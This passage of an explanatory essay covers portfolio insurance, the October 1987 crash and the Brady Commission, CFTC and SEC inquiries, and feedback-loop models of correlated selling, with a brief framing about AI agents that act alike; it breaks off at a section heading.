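# Portfolio insurance, feedback loops and the 1987 crash: what they teach about AI agents that act alike

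## What was portfolio insurance, and how did it work?

Portfolio insurance was a 1980s investment technique meant to keep a fund's value above a minimum set in advance. The fund sold shares, or contracts tied to their price, as the market fell and bought them back as it rose. In October 1987, US share prices fell by almost a third in four trading days while funds using the technique sold heavily. Economists have disagreed ever since about how much of the fall this selling caused. The dispute raises the more general question of what happens when many automated actors follow nearly the same rule. That question now applies to AI agents, which are systems built on language models that decide and act with little human intervention, for example by placing orders in a market. Many of these agents may run on a few similar models and so respond alike to the same event.

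### Shares, futures and options

A share is part-ownership of a company. A share index tracks the combined price of a fixed list of shares. The Dow Jones Industrial Average (the Dow) covers 30 large US companies, and the Standard & Poor's 500 (S&P 500) covers 500.

Stock index futures are contracts to buy or sell the value of an index at a later date. The two sides settle in cash rather than shares, according to how far the index has moved, so a fund that has sold futures gains roughly a dollar for every dollar the index loses. In 1987 most index futures traded in Chicago, while the shares traded mainly on the New York Stock Exchange.

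Index arbitrage normally keeps the prices of futures and shares close together. When futures are too cheap compared with the shares, arbitrageurs buy futures and sell the shares, and they do the reverse when futures are too expensive. They earn the difference, and their trades carry price moves from one market to the other. Both markets also relied on market makers, dealers who use their own money and inventory to buy when others want to sell and sell when others want to buy. In New York, a single dealer called the specialist had this duty for each stock, while in Chicago many dealers competed.

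A put option is the right, but not the obligation, to sell something at a fixed price on a later date. A fund that holds shares can buy a put to rule out a large loss, in exchange for a little of any gain. Abken gives an example in *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*, an article that the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta published just after the crash. A fund buys a share index at 200, along with a put that lets it sell the index at 200. If the index ends at 150, the put is worth 50, so the fund has 200 less the price of the put. If the index ends at 250, the put expires worthless and the fund has 250 less the price of the put.

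### Making the option instead of buying it

Hayne Leland, a finance professor at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed a put's resemblance to an insurance policy during a sleepless night in September 1976, according to *Still a believer*, an interview in the South China Morning Post. Exchange-traded puts did not suit the idea well. Even in 1987, Abken notes, listed index options lasted nine months at most and offered only a few fixed exercise prices, while insurance programmes typically ran for one to five years. Leland and his Berkeley colleague Mark Rubinstein therefore worked out how a fund could produce the effect of a put by trading.

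They drew on the option pricing theory that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973. On its assumptions, a changing mix of shares and Treasury bills (short-term government debt, the standard safe asset) can match an option's value at every moment. In Abken's notation, for a fund holding one unit of the index plus a put,

value of the insured fund = N₁ × index + N₂ × present value of the floor.

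The floor is the put's fixed price, and N₁ and N₂ are numbers between zero and one. When the index is far above the floor, N₁ is close to one and the fund holds almost only shares. When the index is far below the floor, N₁ is close to zero and the fund holds almost only bills that will grow to the floor value. In between, the theory gives the right mix based on the index level, the floor, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility of the index, meaning how widely its price swings. Managers have to estimate volatility, which makes it the difficult input.

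Abken simulated such a fund on actual prices from September 1986. On 11 September the S&P 500 fell 4.8 per cent, and the calculation required the fund to cut its share holdings by 45 per cent. Since 3 September the insured fund had lost 1.0 per cent and an uninsured one 5.9 per cent. The market then recovered, and by 1 December the uninsured fund was up 0.41 per cent, counting dividends, while the insured fund was down 0.60 per cent. The insured fund had sold shares after falls and bought them after rises, which loses money when the market ends where it began.

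### The floor and the multiplier

A simpler rule needs no option theory. Perold and Sharpe (1995), in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, the reprint of an article from early 1988, state it in one line:

shares held = multiplier × (fund value − floor).

The amount in brackets is the cushion, the money the fund can afford to lose. A $100m fund with a floor of $80m and a multiplier of 3 has a cushion of $20m, so it holds $60m of shares and puts the other $40m in bills. The table shows what happens to this fund when share prices fall by 10 per cent twice, leaving out interest and trading costs.

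| $ million | Shares before trading | Bills before trading | Fund value | Cushion | Shares the rule allows | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | none |
| After a 10% fall | 54.0 | 40.0 | 94.0 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 12.0 |
| After a second 10% fall | 37.8 | 52.0 | 89.8 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |

The first fall costs the fund $6m and makes it sell twice that amount. To see why, write m for the multiplier, E for the shares held and C for the cushion, so that E = mC. If shares fall by a fraction x, the fund loses Ex. Its shares are now worth E − Ex, and its cushion has shrunk to C − Ex. The rule allows holdings of m(C − Ex), which equals E − mEx. The fund has to sell the difference:

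sales = (E − Ex) − (E − mEx) = (m − 1) × E × x.

The fund's sales equal the multiplier minus one, times the value of the shares it holds, times the percentage fall, x. For the first fall that is 2 × $60m × 10 per cent, or $12m, and for the second it is 2 × $42m × 10 per cent, or $8.4m. When prices rise, x is negative and the fund buys.

The formula also covers investors who want no insurance. With a multiplier of one, the fund holds what it has and never trades. With a multiplier below one, the investor buys shares after prices fall and sells after they rise. Perold and Sharpe describe an investor who always keeps 60 per cent of a portfolio in shares, which amounts to a multiplier of 0.6 and a floor of zero. After a 10 per cent fall in share prices, that investor buys $2.40 of shares for every $100 of the original portfolio. Such investors are natural buyers for the shares that funds with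 multipliers above one need to sell.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up to investigate the crash, found that a typical insurance model called for selling more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after a 10 per cent decline. The fund in the table sells 20 per cent of its original shares, so its multiplier of 3 is not an extreme choice.

In the table, the sales get smaller as the fund nears its floor, because fewer shares remain. Under the option version, selling could instead speed up in the middle of a decline. Bookstaber (2017), who ran such programmes at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, explains in *The Crash of 1987* that a fund copying a put makes only small adjustments while it is far above the floor, and larger ones for the same price move as it comes closer.

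### What the method needs

Neither version can protect a fund from a price that jumps. If shares fall by a fraction x before the fund can sell, it loses Ex, or mCx, which exceeds the cushion C when x is greater than 1/m. With a multiplier of 3, a sudden fall of more than one third breaks the floor. If shares open 40 per cent lower, for example, the $60m of shares is worth $36m and the whole fund $76m. That is $4m below the floor, and selling then cannot recover the shortfall. The fund could withstand a sudden fall of up to one half with a multiplier of 2, but only one fifth with a multiplier of 5.

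Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, names low transaction costs and continuous prices as preconditions for all such programmes. Transaction costs must be low because the fund trades often and loses some money each time the market falls and recovers. Prices must move without gaps so that the fund can sell on the way down at prices near those in its calculation. In theory, the fund would adjust its holdings at every instant. Real programmes adjusted them at intervals and accepted some error, because constant trading would have been ruinously expensive.

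The word "insurance" obscured this dependence. *Alternative Paths to Portfolio Insurance* (Rubinstein, 1985) defined true portfolio insurance as a portfolio plus a policy that guarantees it against loss up to a set date, with zero probability of loss. When a fund buys a put, the seller owes it the payoff whatever path the price took. A fund that copies a put relies instead on its own future sales, and buyers may be scarce if many other funds are following the same instructions.

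### Why pension funds bought it

Pension funds were the main customers. The Dow had climbed from 777 in August 1982 to 2,722 in August 1987, and insurance offered the funds a way to stay in the market without risking all of that gain. The Task Force reported that many funds also bought more shares than before, reasoning that insurance would let them get out quickly if the market fell sharply.

Portfolio insurance lowered returns in good years. Clarke and Arnott (1987), in *The Cost of Portfolio Insurance*, call this forgone gain the most important cost. *An Empirical Study of Portfolio Insurance* estimated the cost by simulating one-year programmes from 240 different starting months between 1963 and 1983. On average, a floor that ruled out any loss reduced returns by 1.70 percentage points a year, and a floor that allowed a 5 per cent loss reduced them by 0.83. The effect varied widely between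 years. In Abken's simulations for 1974, a fund with a no-loss floor gained 2.2 per cent, while an uninsured S&P 500 fund lost 25.9 per cent. In 1986 the insured fund gained 9.4 per cent and the uninsured one 19.7 per cent.

People already disagreed about whether a pension fund with decades ahead of it should pay this price. Ring (1986) reported a debate between Bruce Jacobs, a money manager who thought the buyers might be sacrificing returns to short-term goals, and John O'Brien, Leland and Rubinstein's business partner, who said that insured investors would do better in the long run than uninsured ones. O'Brien's claim is hard to reconcile with the simulated costs, unless the insurance led funds to hold more shares than they would otherwise have dared to, as it did for many of them.

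In practice, when the market fell, most programmes sold index futures and kept their shares. A fund that owns shares and has sold futures against them is in nearly the same position as one that owns Treasury bills, because gains on one side offset losses on the other. The fund in the table could thus have sold $12m of futures instead of $12m of shares. Futures orders went through faster, and Abken put the cost of trading them at 0.33 per cent of the amount traded, against 1 per cent for shares and bills. Futures also suited the firms that sold portfolio insurance. According to the Task Force, several large ones had authority to trade only futures and no access to their clients' shares. However, the futures price could drift away from the index, and in 14 of Abken's 36 three-month simulations the futures version cost more than the version with bills, despite its cheaper trading.

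### From one firm to $60–90 billion

By Bookstaber's account, Leland, Rubinstein and O'Brien founded Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates in 1981. At the start of each day, the firm ran the Black-Scholes model and sent its clients hedging instructions, which the clients' own managers carried out. The underlying theory was public, and competitors soon appeared. Bookstaber ran programmes for Chrysler, Ford and Gillette. *The great crash*, a *Fortune* article (Taylor, 1987), lists Wells Fargo, Bankers Trust and Morgan Guaranty among the other providers.

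The programmes were similar but not identical. Abken points out that managers used judgement in estimating volatility and deciding when to adjust a hedge, and that some switched between methods. But all the programmes sold after the market fell, and many started from the same formula.

The Task Force estimates that portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of shares at the time of the crash, after growing more than fourfold during 1987. Taylor estimates that the total rose from about $15 billion to perhaps $60 billion over two years, which would be about 6 per cent of pension funds' shareholdings and 2 per cent of the whole US market. Perold and Sharpe argue that if more and more investors sell as prices fall, there will be too few buyers in a declining market, prices will swing more widely, and the strategy will cost more to carry out. They observe that buying and holding is the only strategy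 everyone could follow.

### How the programmes performed in the crash

Rubinstein wrote in 1988 that the crash undermined both preconditions, because trading became expensive and prices moved in jumps. Most programmes still met their minimum returns, but many did worse than their users had expected. He attributed the differences in their performance mainly to how much they had already hedged when the crash came, and much less to how much they traded during it. Conservative programmes, with perhaps half of their shares hedged, probably did better than aggressive ones.

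Rubinstein had helped to invent and sell the product, and other accounts from the time are more critical. Abken writes that insured portfolios fell below their floors. One prominent insurer, according to Abken, hesitated because futures had become so cheap relative to the index, and sold less than half of what its programmes called for. Another account comes from an insurer who told Taylor that its customers had lost a few percentage points more than their supposed limit of 5 to 10 per cent. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a failure, because the floor of a copied put applies at the end of the programme, and a fund can be below it before then.

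The multiplier makes Rubinstein's account believable, at least for cautious funds. The Dow fell by 31 per cent between the close on 13 October and the close on 19 October. If the $100m fund from the table had not traded during that time, it would have lost $18.6m of its $20m cushion and finished just above the floor. A fund with the same floor and a multiplier of 5 would have started with all its money in shares and finished at $69m, below the floor.

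Within weeks of the crash, Abken reports, the value of assets under portfolio insurance had reportedly fallen by half as clients abandoned it. Rubinstein expected those who still wanted protection to make more use of listed options, whose payout does not depend on being able to trade while the market is falling.

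## What happened in October 1987, and what did the official inquiries find?

The decline began with two pieces of news on Wednesday 14 October 1987. At 8.30 am the US government announced a trade deficit of $15.7 billion for August, about $1.5 billion more than traders had expected. They sold dollars and then Treasury bonds, which pushed the yield on the 30-year bond above 10 per cent for the first time in two years and made shares look less attractive than bonds. The same day, members of the House committee that writes tax law proposed ending tax benefits for financing takeovers, and speculators who held shares in likely takeover targets began to sell them. By the close the Dow had lost 95 points, or 3.8 per cent.

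The most detailed chronology of the next few days comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, often called the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. It had 60 days to find out what happened. Its staff collected trade records from the exchanges and spoke to hundreds of market participants.

### The backlog on Friday evening

On Thursday portfolio insurers sold about 2,500 futures contracts, worth $380 million, in the first half hour. The Dow recovered almost completely by mid-afternoon, then dropped 53 points in the last 30 minutes. On Friday it fell another 108 points, its largest one-day loss in points until then, while portfolio insurers sold $2.1 billion of futures.

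Share prices were now about 10 per cent lower than on Wednesday morning. A fall of that size typically required insured funds to sell 20 per cent of their shares, so on the lower estimate of $60 billion under insurance, they should already have sold $12 billion. The Task Force found that they had sold less than $4 billion, which left at least $8 billion of sales overdue before Monday's opening. In an extreme case, an adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares, even though the client had followed the adviser's instructions exactly up to Friday.

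A few mutual funds, which pool investors' money and let them withdraw it at short notice, also had a backlog of shares to sell. On Friday alone, their customers withdrew $750 million more than the funds raised by selling shares.

### Monday 19 October

Before New York opened on Monday, orders to sell almost $500 million of shares were waiting in DOT, the exchange's automated system for delivering orders. Many specialists could not find enough buyers and delayed opening their stocks by up to an hour. The published indices still used Friday's prices for those stocks, which made futures seem far cheaper than shares. Arbitrageurs therefore sold shares, planning to buy futures later. When the stocks opened, their prices were much lower than the arbitrageurs had assumed. Shortly before 11.00 they rushed to buy futures, and the market rallied for about an hour.

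Selling by portfolio insurers then ended the rally. Between 11.40 and 2.00 they sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares, and the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. One institution sold 13 batches of shares, each worth almost $100 million, before it stopped around 2.00.

By then arbitrage was breaking down. DOT received orders for 396 million shares that day and its printers could not keep up, so arbitrageurs did not know what price they would get for the shares they sold. Some withdrew and were no longer buying futures. Futures fell to 20 index points below the S&P 500. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and closed at 1,738, down 508 points or 22.6 per cent. S&P 500 futures lost 29 per cent.

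### Tuesday 20 October

At 8.15 on Tuesday the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced that it was ready to supply money to the financial system. Shares and futures opened sharply higher, and the Dow gained nearly 200 points in the first hour. At 10.00 futures began to fall, as portfolio insurers and traders sold more than others would buy. By 12.15 futures had fallen 27 per cent, and at their lowest they implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the Dow itself was just above 1,700. The New York Stock Exchange had barred brokers from using DOT for arbitrage on their own account that morning, so few arbitrageurs were buying the cheap futures.

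Trading then stopped in one place after another. The Chicago Board Options Exchange suspended trading at 11.45 because too few of the underlying stocks were open. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where S&P 500 futures traded, followed at 12.15, partly because of a rumour that New York was about to close. In New York, trading in 175 stocks stopped at some point during the day. While the CME was shut, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. The CME reopened just after 1.00, portfolio insurers resumed selling, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. It began to recover at around 2.00, after several large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares, and finished the day up 102 points.

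The Task Force considered midday on Tuesday more dangerous than Monday's fall, because of doubts about payment. A futures clearinghouse collects money from traders who have lost and passes it to those who have gained. On Monday the CME's clearinghouse demanded $1.6 billion from the losers during the day, but under its rules it did not pay the winners until the next day. Two large firms then waited until after 3.00 on Tuesday for $1.5 billion. After unfounded rumours spread that clearinghouses and banks were failing, some investors refused to buy futures and some banks cut back their lending to traders.

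### The Brady Commission's explanation

According to the Task Force, the news of 14 October started the decline, and a small group of institutions made it much worse. Portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds had to sell, whatever the price. Other traders could see that the insurers were behind on their selling and could estimate how much they still had to sell. These traders sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply once the insurers had sold. Their sales lowered prices further, and each fall increased the amount that the insurers' formulas required them to sell.

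Most portfolio insurers sold futures in Chicago, and their selling spread to the New York stock market in two ways. On Monday arbitrageurs bought $1.7 billion of futures and sold shares of the same value. Institutions also sold $2.3 billion of shares in baskets, and most of this was insurance selling that had moved to New York because futures had become so cheap. Together these sales made up almost 20 per cent of New York's volume.

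When arbitrage failed, the two markets fell separately, and each made the other worse. Portfolio insurers without access to their clients' shares kept selling futures at very low prices. Many share investors were not permitted to buy futures, however cheap. Investors who could buy either thought shares looked expensive next to futures and took the low futures price as a forecast of further falls, which the Task Force called a "billboard" effect. The Task Force did not think a faster DOT would have solved the problem, because arbitrage could never have handled the roughly $25 billion of sales that the formulas required.

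The market makers could not have bought that much either. New York's specialists had at most $3 billion to spend on Monday morning, and they bought $486 million of shares over the day. In a sample of 50 large stocks, 30 per cent of the specialists sold more than they bought on Monday, and 82 per cent did on Tuesday. In Chicago, dealers bought a net $221 million on Monday, about 1 per cent of volume, and after 2.30 pm they stopped countering the fall in prices.

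The Task Force concluded that shares, futures and options were economically one market. Portfolio insurers had treated futures as a separate market where they could sell huge amounts with little effect on prices. But the buyers of futures largely relied on being able to sell shares, so both markets drew on the same limited supply of buyers. The Task Force called the ease of trading on normal days an "illusion of liquidity".

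### What insurers sold

The table gives the Task Force's figures for portfolio insurers' trades in S&P 500 futures and New York shares. The last column shows total sales minus total purchases.

| $ million | Futures sold | Futures bought | Shares sold | Shares bought | Net sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 October | 534 | 71 | no figure | no figure | 463 (futures only) |
| Thu 15 October | 968 | 171 | 257 | 201 | 853 |
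| Fri 16 October | 2,123 | 109 | 566 | 161 | 2,419 |
| Mon 19 October | 4,037 | 113 | 1,748 | 449 | 5,223 |
| Tue 20 October | 2,818 | 505 | 698 | 863 | 2,148 |

Net sales over the five days came to about $11 billion. The Task Force estimated that the formulas required sales of $20–30 billion, so insurers carried out between about a third and just over half of these sales. The samples leave out small accounts and some brokers, so the true total may be higher.

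Portfolio insurers made 14 per cent of futures sales on Wednesday and 43 per cent on Monday, excluding sales by market makers. Three of them sold $2.8 billion of Monday's $4 billion in futures, and three made nearly all of the insurers' share sales. Selling in general was also concentrated, with four institutions making 14 per cent of all share sales in New York on Monday and ten making about half of the futures sales, again excluding market makers.

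In New York on Monday, mutual funds sold $2.2 billion of shares and bought $1.9 billion. Portfolio insurers sold less, $1.7 billion, but among the groups in the sample they were by far the largest net sellers in both markets.

The same tables give weaker support to the claim that other traders sold ahead of the insurers. The investors the Task Force calls "trading-oriented" sold about $500 million more futures than they bought on Wednesday. On Thursday and Friday their purchases and sales of shares and futures almost cancelled out, and on Monday they bought about $1.5 billion more than they sold. These daily totals do not refute the claim, because they would not show a trader selling in the morning and buying back in the afternoon. But the evidence for the traders' motive has to come from the interviews and the order of trades within each day.

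### The recommendations

The Task Force wanted one agency to coordinate the rules that affect the markets for shares, futures and options, and thought the Federal Reserve well qualified to do it. It proposed a single clearing system for all three markets, so that somebody could see a firm's whole position. It also wanted margins, the deposits that traders must put down, to be more consistent across the markets. On 19 October a professional hedger could take a $130,000 position in futures with $7,500, while the same position in shares required about $35,000.

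It also proposed circuit breakers, which would halt trading in all the markets together. Halts would give traders time to settle their debts, give buyers time to appear, and make it harder for portfolio insurers to believe that they could sell without limit. Finally, it proposed records that identify the final customer behind every trade. The futures exchanges already had these, but the stock exchanges recorded only the broker.

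### The futures regulator's objections

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, instead blamed Monday's fall on a "massive change in investors' perceptions". Its staff tested what they called the cascade theory, in which insurers' sales lower futures prices, arbitrage passes the drop on to shares, and lower share prices trigger more insurance sales. They rejected it as an explanation of Monday's fall in the *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October* (1988).

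The staff first pointed to the size of the arbitrage sales. Arbitrageurs sold about 38 million shares on Monday, only 6 per cent of New York's volume. One mutual fund group sold 17.5 million shares in the first half hour, nearly three times what arbitrageurs sold in that time. The staff added that from 10.00 onwards, other basket sales exceeded arbitrage sales in every half hour. But much of that other selling was portfolio insurance carried out directly in shares, so this last comparison is less favourable to the insurers than it sounds. These insurance sales came to 39.9 million shares, and one pension fund made more than two-thirds of them.

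The second argument was about timing. Arbitrage dwindled after 2 p.m. on Monday, before the steepest part of the fall, and hedgers' futures sales did not peak when prices were weakest. This is evidence against a simple cascade, in which arbitrage and hedgers' selling continue together. It is weaker evidence against the Task Force's account, which attributes the steepness of the last fall partly to arbitrage having stopped.

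The CFTC also doubted that futures had led shares down on Monday morning. Its staff built a substitute index for each day from stocks that had traded in at least 90 per cent of the day's five-minute intervals. Futures seemed to lead the published S&P 500 by as much as 15 minutes, but the lead shrank or disappeared when staff used the substitute index. Much of the morning's apparent gap between futures prices and the higher published index therefore arose because the index included out-of-date share prices, as the Task Force also recognised. On Tuesday futures traded at a large discount all day, which the CFTC attributed to portfolio insurers selling when there were no arbitrageurs to buy.

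Finally, the staff pointed out that prices did not bounce back. The Dow ended the year at 1,940, having recovered less than a quarter of what it had lost since 1 October. That suggests a lasting change in what investors thought shares were worth. The starting date matters, though, because the Dow had regained about 40 per cent of the points it lost on 19 October alone.

The staff's interviews show that the insurers behaved differently. One manager sold futures on Monday until it reached the largest position the exchange allowed it. A pension fund stopped selling around noon, against its program's instructions, because futures had become too cheap to sell. A smaller fund completed most of its hedging on Monday and bought back some of the futures on Tuesday. Fund managers also told the CFTC they would have sold shares if they had been unable to sell futures.

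### The securities regulator and the exchanges

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and share options, published *The October 1987 Market Break* in February 1988. The SEC's chairman summarised the findings for senators in *Testimony of David S. Ruder* (1988). The staff thought changed views of the economy had triggered the decline. They regarded institutions' share sales as the largest direct cause of Monday's low opening. They attributed the last hour's fall mainly to panic selling with hardly any buyers. Institutions' large sales of shares and futures were "not the 'sole cause'" of the crash but had made it faster and deeper.

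The SEC and the CFTC had collected much of their data in a joint survey, and they agreed on the totals. Arbitrage, portfolio insurance and other basket sales made up nearly 15 per cent of New York's volume on Monday. The CFTC emphasised percentages for the whole day, while Ruder emphasised the peaks. Between 1.00 and 2.00 that afternoon, portfolio insurance and arbitrage together made up more than 40 per cent of the volume in S&P 500 stocks, and they exceeded 60 per cent in three ten-minute intervals.

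The CME had appointed its own committee under the economist Merton Miller, which reported in December 1987. According to a comparison of the inquiries by the law professor Roberta Karmel, reprinted in the bibliography *October 19* (Grundfest, 1988), Miller's committee found that arbitrage had not played a major role, that low margins on futures had not worsened the crash, and that the futures market had been a "net absorber of selling pressure". The Task Force's figures give the last finding some support. Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures on Monday and arbitrageurs passed only $1.7 billion on to New York, so other buyers in Chicago took the rest, at prices that fell by 29 per cent.

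The committee accepted that portfolio insurance had contributed to the selling, but expected the problem to correct itself because users had learned that they could not all exit the market smoothly at once. None of the inquiries Karmel compared suggested restricting institutions' use of portfolio insurance or arbitrage.

### Where the inquiries disagree

The inquiries seem to disagree partly because they measured nearly the same sales against different totals. The Task Force counted 34,446 futures contracts sold by portfolio insurers on Monday, or over 40 per cent of the market excluding market makers. The CFTC counted 32,700 in a slightly wider category of institutional hedging, or 20 per cent of total volume. In earlier CFTC data from 16 large firms, insurers accounted for 12 to 24 per cent of futures sales, and arbitrage for about 9 per cent of New York's volume.

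The Task Force and the CFTC disagree on a few facts. The Task Force found that Chicago's dealers stopped buying into the decline after 2.30 on Monday, while the CFTC found that they absorbed customers' sales even when the market fell most. The Task Force also attributed a 45-point drop in the Dow in the middle of Wednesday 14 October mainly to portfolio insurers, but the CFTC's records show that hedgers never sold more than 800 contracts in any half hour that day, or more than 12 per cent of futures volume.

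The inquiries disagreed most over who should regulate the markets, and their conclusions closely matched their own interests. The SEC's commissioners voted three to two to ask for the final say over important decisions affecting both shares and futures. The CFTC, which would have lost power, saw no need for major change. The CME, which made its money from futures, chose the members of its own committee, including Myron Scholes, co-author of the formula behind portfolio insurance. The Brady Commission had no regulatory powers to protect, but it relied on staff and services lent by Wall Street firms, including several large investment banks. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, declined the role the commission had proposed for him. Karmel, herself a director of the New York Stock Exchange, thought all the studies were biased, though not necessarily wrong. She noted that none of them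 held Congress or the administration responsible for the country's debts.

### What the trade records leave open

The records show who the large sellers were, roughly when they sold and how much. The timing is less exact than it looks because firms mostly reported when they had entered an order, and on Monday an order could wait a long time before it was executed. The CFTC therefore worked with half-hour intervals. The daily totals are more reliable, and the inquiries' figures for Monday agree well.

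Trade records cannot show what prices would have been without the insurers. The insurers' formulas required selling after prices fell, so they would have sold heavily during a decline whether their selling caused it or only followed it. This problem affects all the inquiries' arguments from timing. The records also omit decisions not to trade. If a fund decided not to buy on Monday because it expected another $8 billion of insurance sales, that decision may have mattered as much as a sale.

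Estimating the insurers' effect therefore requires a theory of how far prices move when somebody sells a given amount, and the official reports did not include one. On a related question, Grundfest thought that better information, more capacity and more liquidity could have prevented 200 to 250 points of Monday's 508-point fall, but he called this estimate "personal, highly subjective, and easily refuted".

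## How can many sensible selling rules together cause a crash?

A fund that sells shares after a fall protects itself as long as its own sales are too small to move the price. When many funds follow the same rule, their combined sales lower the price, so they all have to sell again. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors*, calls this a "cascade effect". Its size depends on how much the funds sell after a given fall and how far those sales lower the price.

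### The loop in symbols

The multiplier rule gives the amount sold. Let A be the total value of the shares that insured funds hold, and m their multiplier. If prices fall by a fraction x, the funds sell

(m − 1) × A × x.

The effect on the price depends on everybody else. Let M be the value of the whole market, and let η (the Greek letter eta) be the demand elasticity, which is the percentage of all shares that buyers will absorb for each one per cent fall in price. The insured funds are selling a fraction (m − 1)Ax/M of the market, so the price has to fall by a further

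(m − 1)Ax / (ηM)

before buyers will take the shares. Dividing by x gives the loop gain, the further fall for each unit of the initial fall:

g = (m − 1)A / (ηM).

The further fall triggers more sales, which cause another fall, and so on. The total fall is x + gx + g²x + …, which equals x/(1 − g) if g is below one. If g is one or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

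Suppose the multiplier is 3 and the insured shares are worth $75 billion, the middle of the Task Force's range, in a market worth $2.2 trillion. After an initial fall of 5 per cent, the funds sell $7.5 billion of shares, or 0.34 per cent of the market. This lowers the price by only another 0.34 per cent if the elasticity is 1, but by 3.4 per cent if it is 0.1. In the second case, further rounds of selling lower the price by another 2.3 per cent, 1.6 per cent and so on.

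| Demand elasticity | Loop gain | Initial fall multiplied by | Total after a 5% fall | Total if insurers' holdings shrink as they sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 3.1 | 15.7% | 12% |
| 0.04 | 1.7 | no limit | no limit | 50% |

These numbers illustrate the formula and do not estimate what happened in 1987. The funds and their rule are the same in the first and last rows, but the difference in elasticity makes their selling harmless in the first and ruinous in the last. Economists still dispute the elasticity's value, and Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) argue that seemingly small imbalances between buyers and sellers could have caused very large crashes.

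The result is also sensitive to small errors when the gain is near one. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives the same formula for AI agents that manage people's savings, and calculates that gains of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 multiply a fall by 2, 5 and 20. Kohli notes that leaving out the "− 1" overstates the gain, because part of the drop in the value of a fund's shares comes from the price fall itself and needs no sale. In the example with an elasticity of 0.1, this mistake would raise the calculated gain from 0.68 to 1.02, wrongly implying that the loop does not die out.

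### What stops a real loop

No market falls without limit, because the insurers eventually run out of shares. Under the multiplier rule, a 1 per cent price fall reduces the value of a fund's shares by m per cent, including what it sells. The number of shares it holds therefore drops by about m − 1 per cent. For a fund that trades continuously with a multiplier of 3, the number of shares is proportional to the square of the price. If p is the price as a fraction of its starting level, the insurers have sold a fraction 1 − p² of their shares, and after an initial 5 per cent fall the price settles where

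ln p = ln 0.95 − (A/ηM)(1 − p²).

The last column of the table comes from this equation. With an elasticity of 0.04, the market falls by half and the funds sell three-quarters of their shares before the loop stops. So the loop does stop as the funds run out of shares to sell, but possibly very late.

Funds may also sell less than the rule requires, as portfolio insurers did in October 1987. If they make only half of the required sales, the gain halves too, from 1.7 to 0.85 in the worst row of the table. But postponed sales can still depress prices if other traders expect them.

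The third brake is the arrival of buyers. Elasticity is low in the first hour, when the only buyers are dealers and others who already have cash. It is higher after some days, when pension funds have moved money and companies have decided to buy back their own shares. The same sales would therefore have a lower gain if they were spread over a month.

Finally, price impact may not grow in proportion to sales. Kohli follows a common finding from trading data that impact grows with the square root of an order's size, so quadrupling sales only doubles the fall in price. The loop's gain then falls as selling increases, which limits the loop. However, impact in his model also rises with volatility, which makes the loop stronger when the market is already turbulent.

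The formula does not explain why buyers should be so scarce. If shares become 10 per cent cheaper only because some funds follow a mechanical rule, other investors ought to want them. Three groups of economists answered that those investors did not know the selling was mechanical.

### Grossman: nobody knew how much insurance there was

Grossman circulated *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (1987) two months before the crash and published it in a journal in 1988. His explanation starts from buyers' need for available money. A pension fund with its money in mortgages cannot quickly sell them to buy cheap shares, and an investment bank may have committed its capital elsewhere. Someone has to keep money free in advance, and will do so only if they expect prices to swing enough to make it worthwhile.

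His model has three dates. At the first date, some investors adopt portfolio insurance, and others, whom he calls market timers, decide how much capital to keep available. At the second, good or bad news arrives, the insured investors trade, and the market timers take the other side as far as their capital allows. At the third, the price returns to the level the news justifies. The more investors are insured and the less capital the timers have kept available, the further the price overshoots at the second date.

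If the timers know how many investors are insured, they can work out how large the overshoot will be and keep enough capital to profit from it, and their trading makes the overshoot smaller. If they do not know, they keep an average amount. In Grossman's example, nobody uses insurance half the time and most investors use it the other half. The average amount of capital then lies idle when nobody is insured and is too small when most investors are.

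Traded put options would solve this problem. If many investors wanted protection, they would bid up the price of puts, and the timers could infer from the high price that large swings were likely. The price could not stay too low or too high, because insurers would buy puts instead of copying them if they were too cheap, and someone would sell puts and cover the risk by trading shares if they were too expensive. When funds copy puts instead of buying them, there is no such price. Neither the timers nor the insurers learn how much insurance there is, so the insurers cannot know what their own protection will cost.

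Grossman gives an example of one investor's plan. Suppose a share costs $10 and can rise or fall by 10 per cent at each step. An investor with $1,000 wants to end with at least $900. One plan is to hold 100 shares and sell them all if the price falls to $9. Another, which copies a put option, is to hold about 69 shares and sell half of them at $9. Both plans work for one investor. But if enough investors have the same plan, news that would have lowered the price to $9 lowers it further, and none of them can count on selling at $9.

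The model is schematic and does not estimate how much insurance is too much. Grossman thought the effects at the time were "minuscule" compared with what would happen if half of all pension fund managers adopted such strategies. He did not conclude that portfolio insurance was harmful, and he wrote that the problem he addressed might never exist.

He also noted that timers could learn how widely insurance was used by watching how much prices swing, provided its use changed slowly. In 1987 it grew too fast for past swings to be a good guide. By the weekend before the crash, though, traders could estimate how much the insurers still had to sell. This fits Grossman's account only because a weekend is too short for investors to free much capital. His model explains the aftermath less well, because it implies that prices recover once more buyers arrive, but most of the October losses remained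 at the end of the year.

### Gennotte and Leland: traders mistook hedging for bad news

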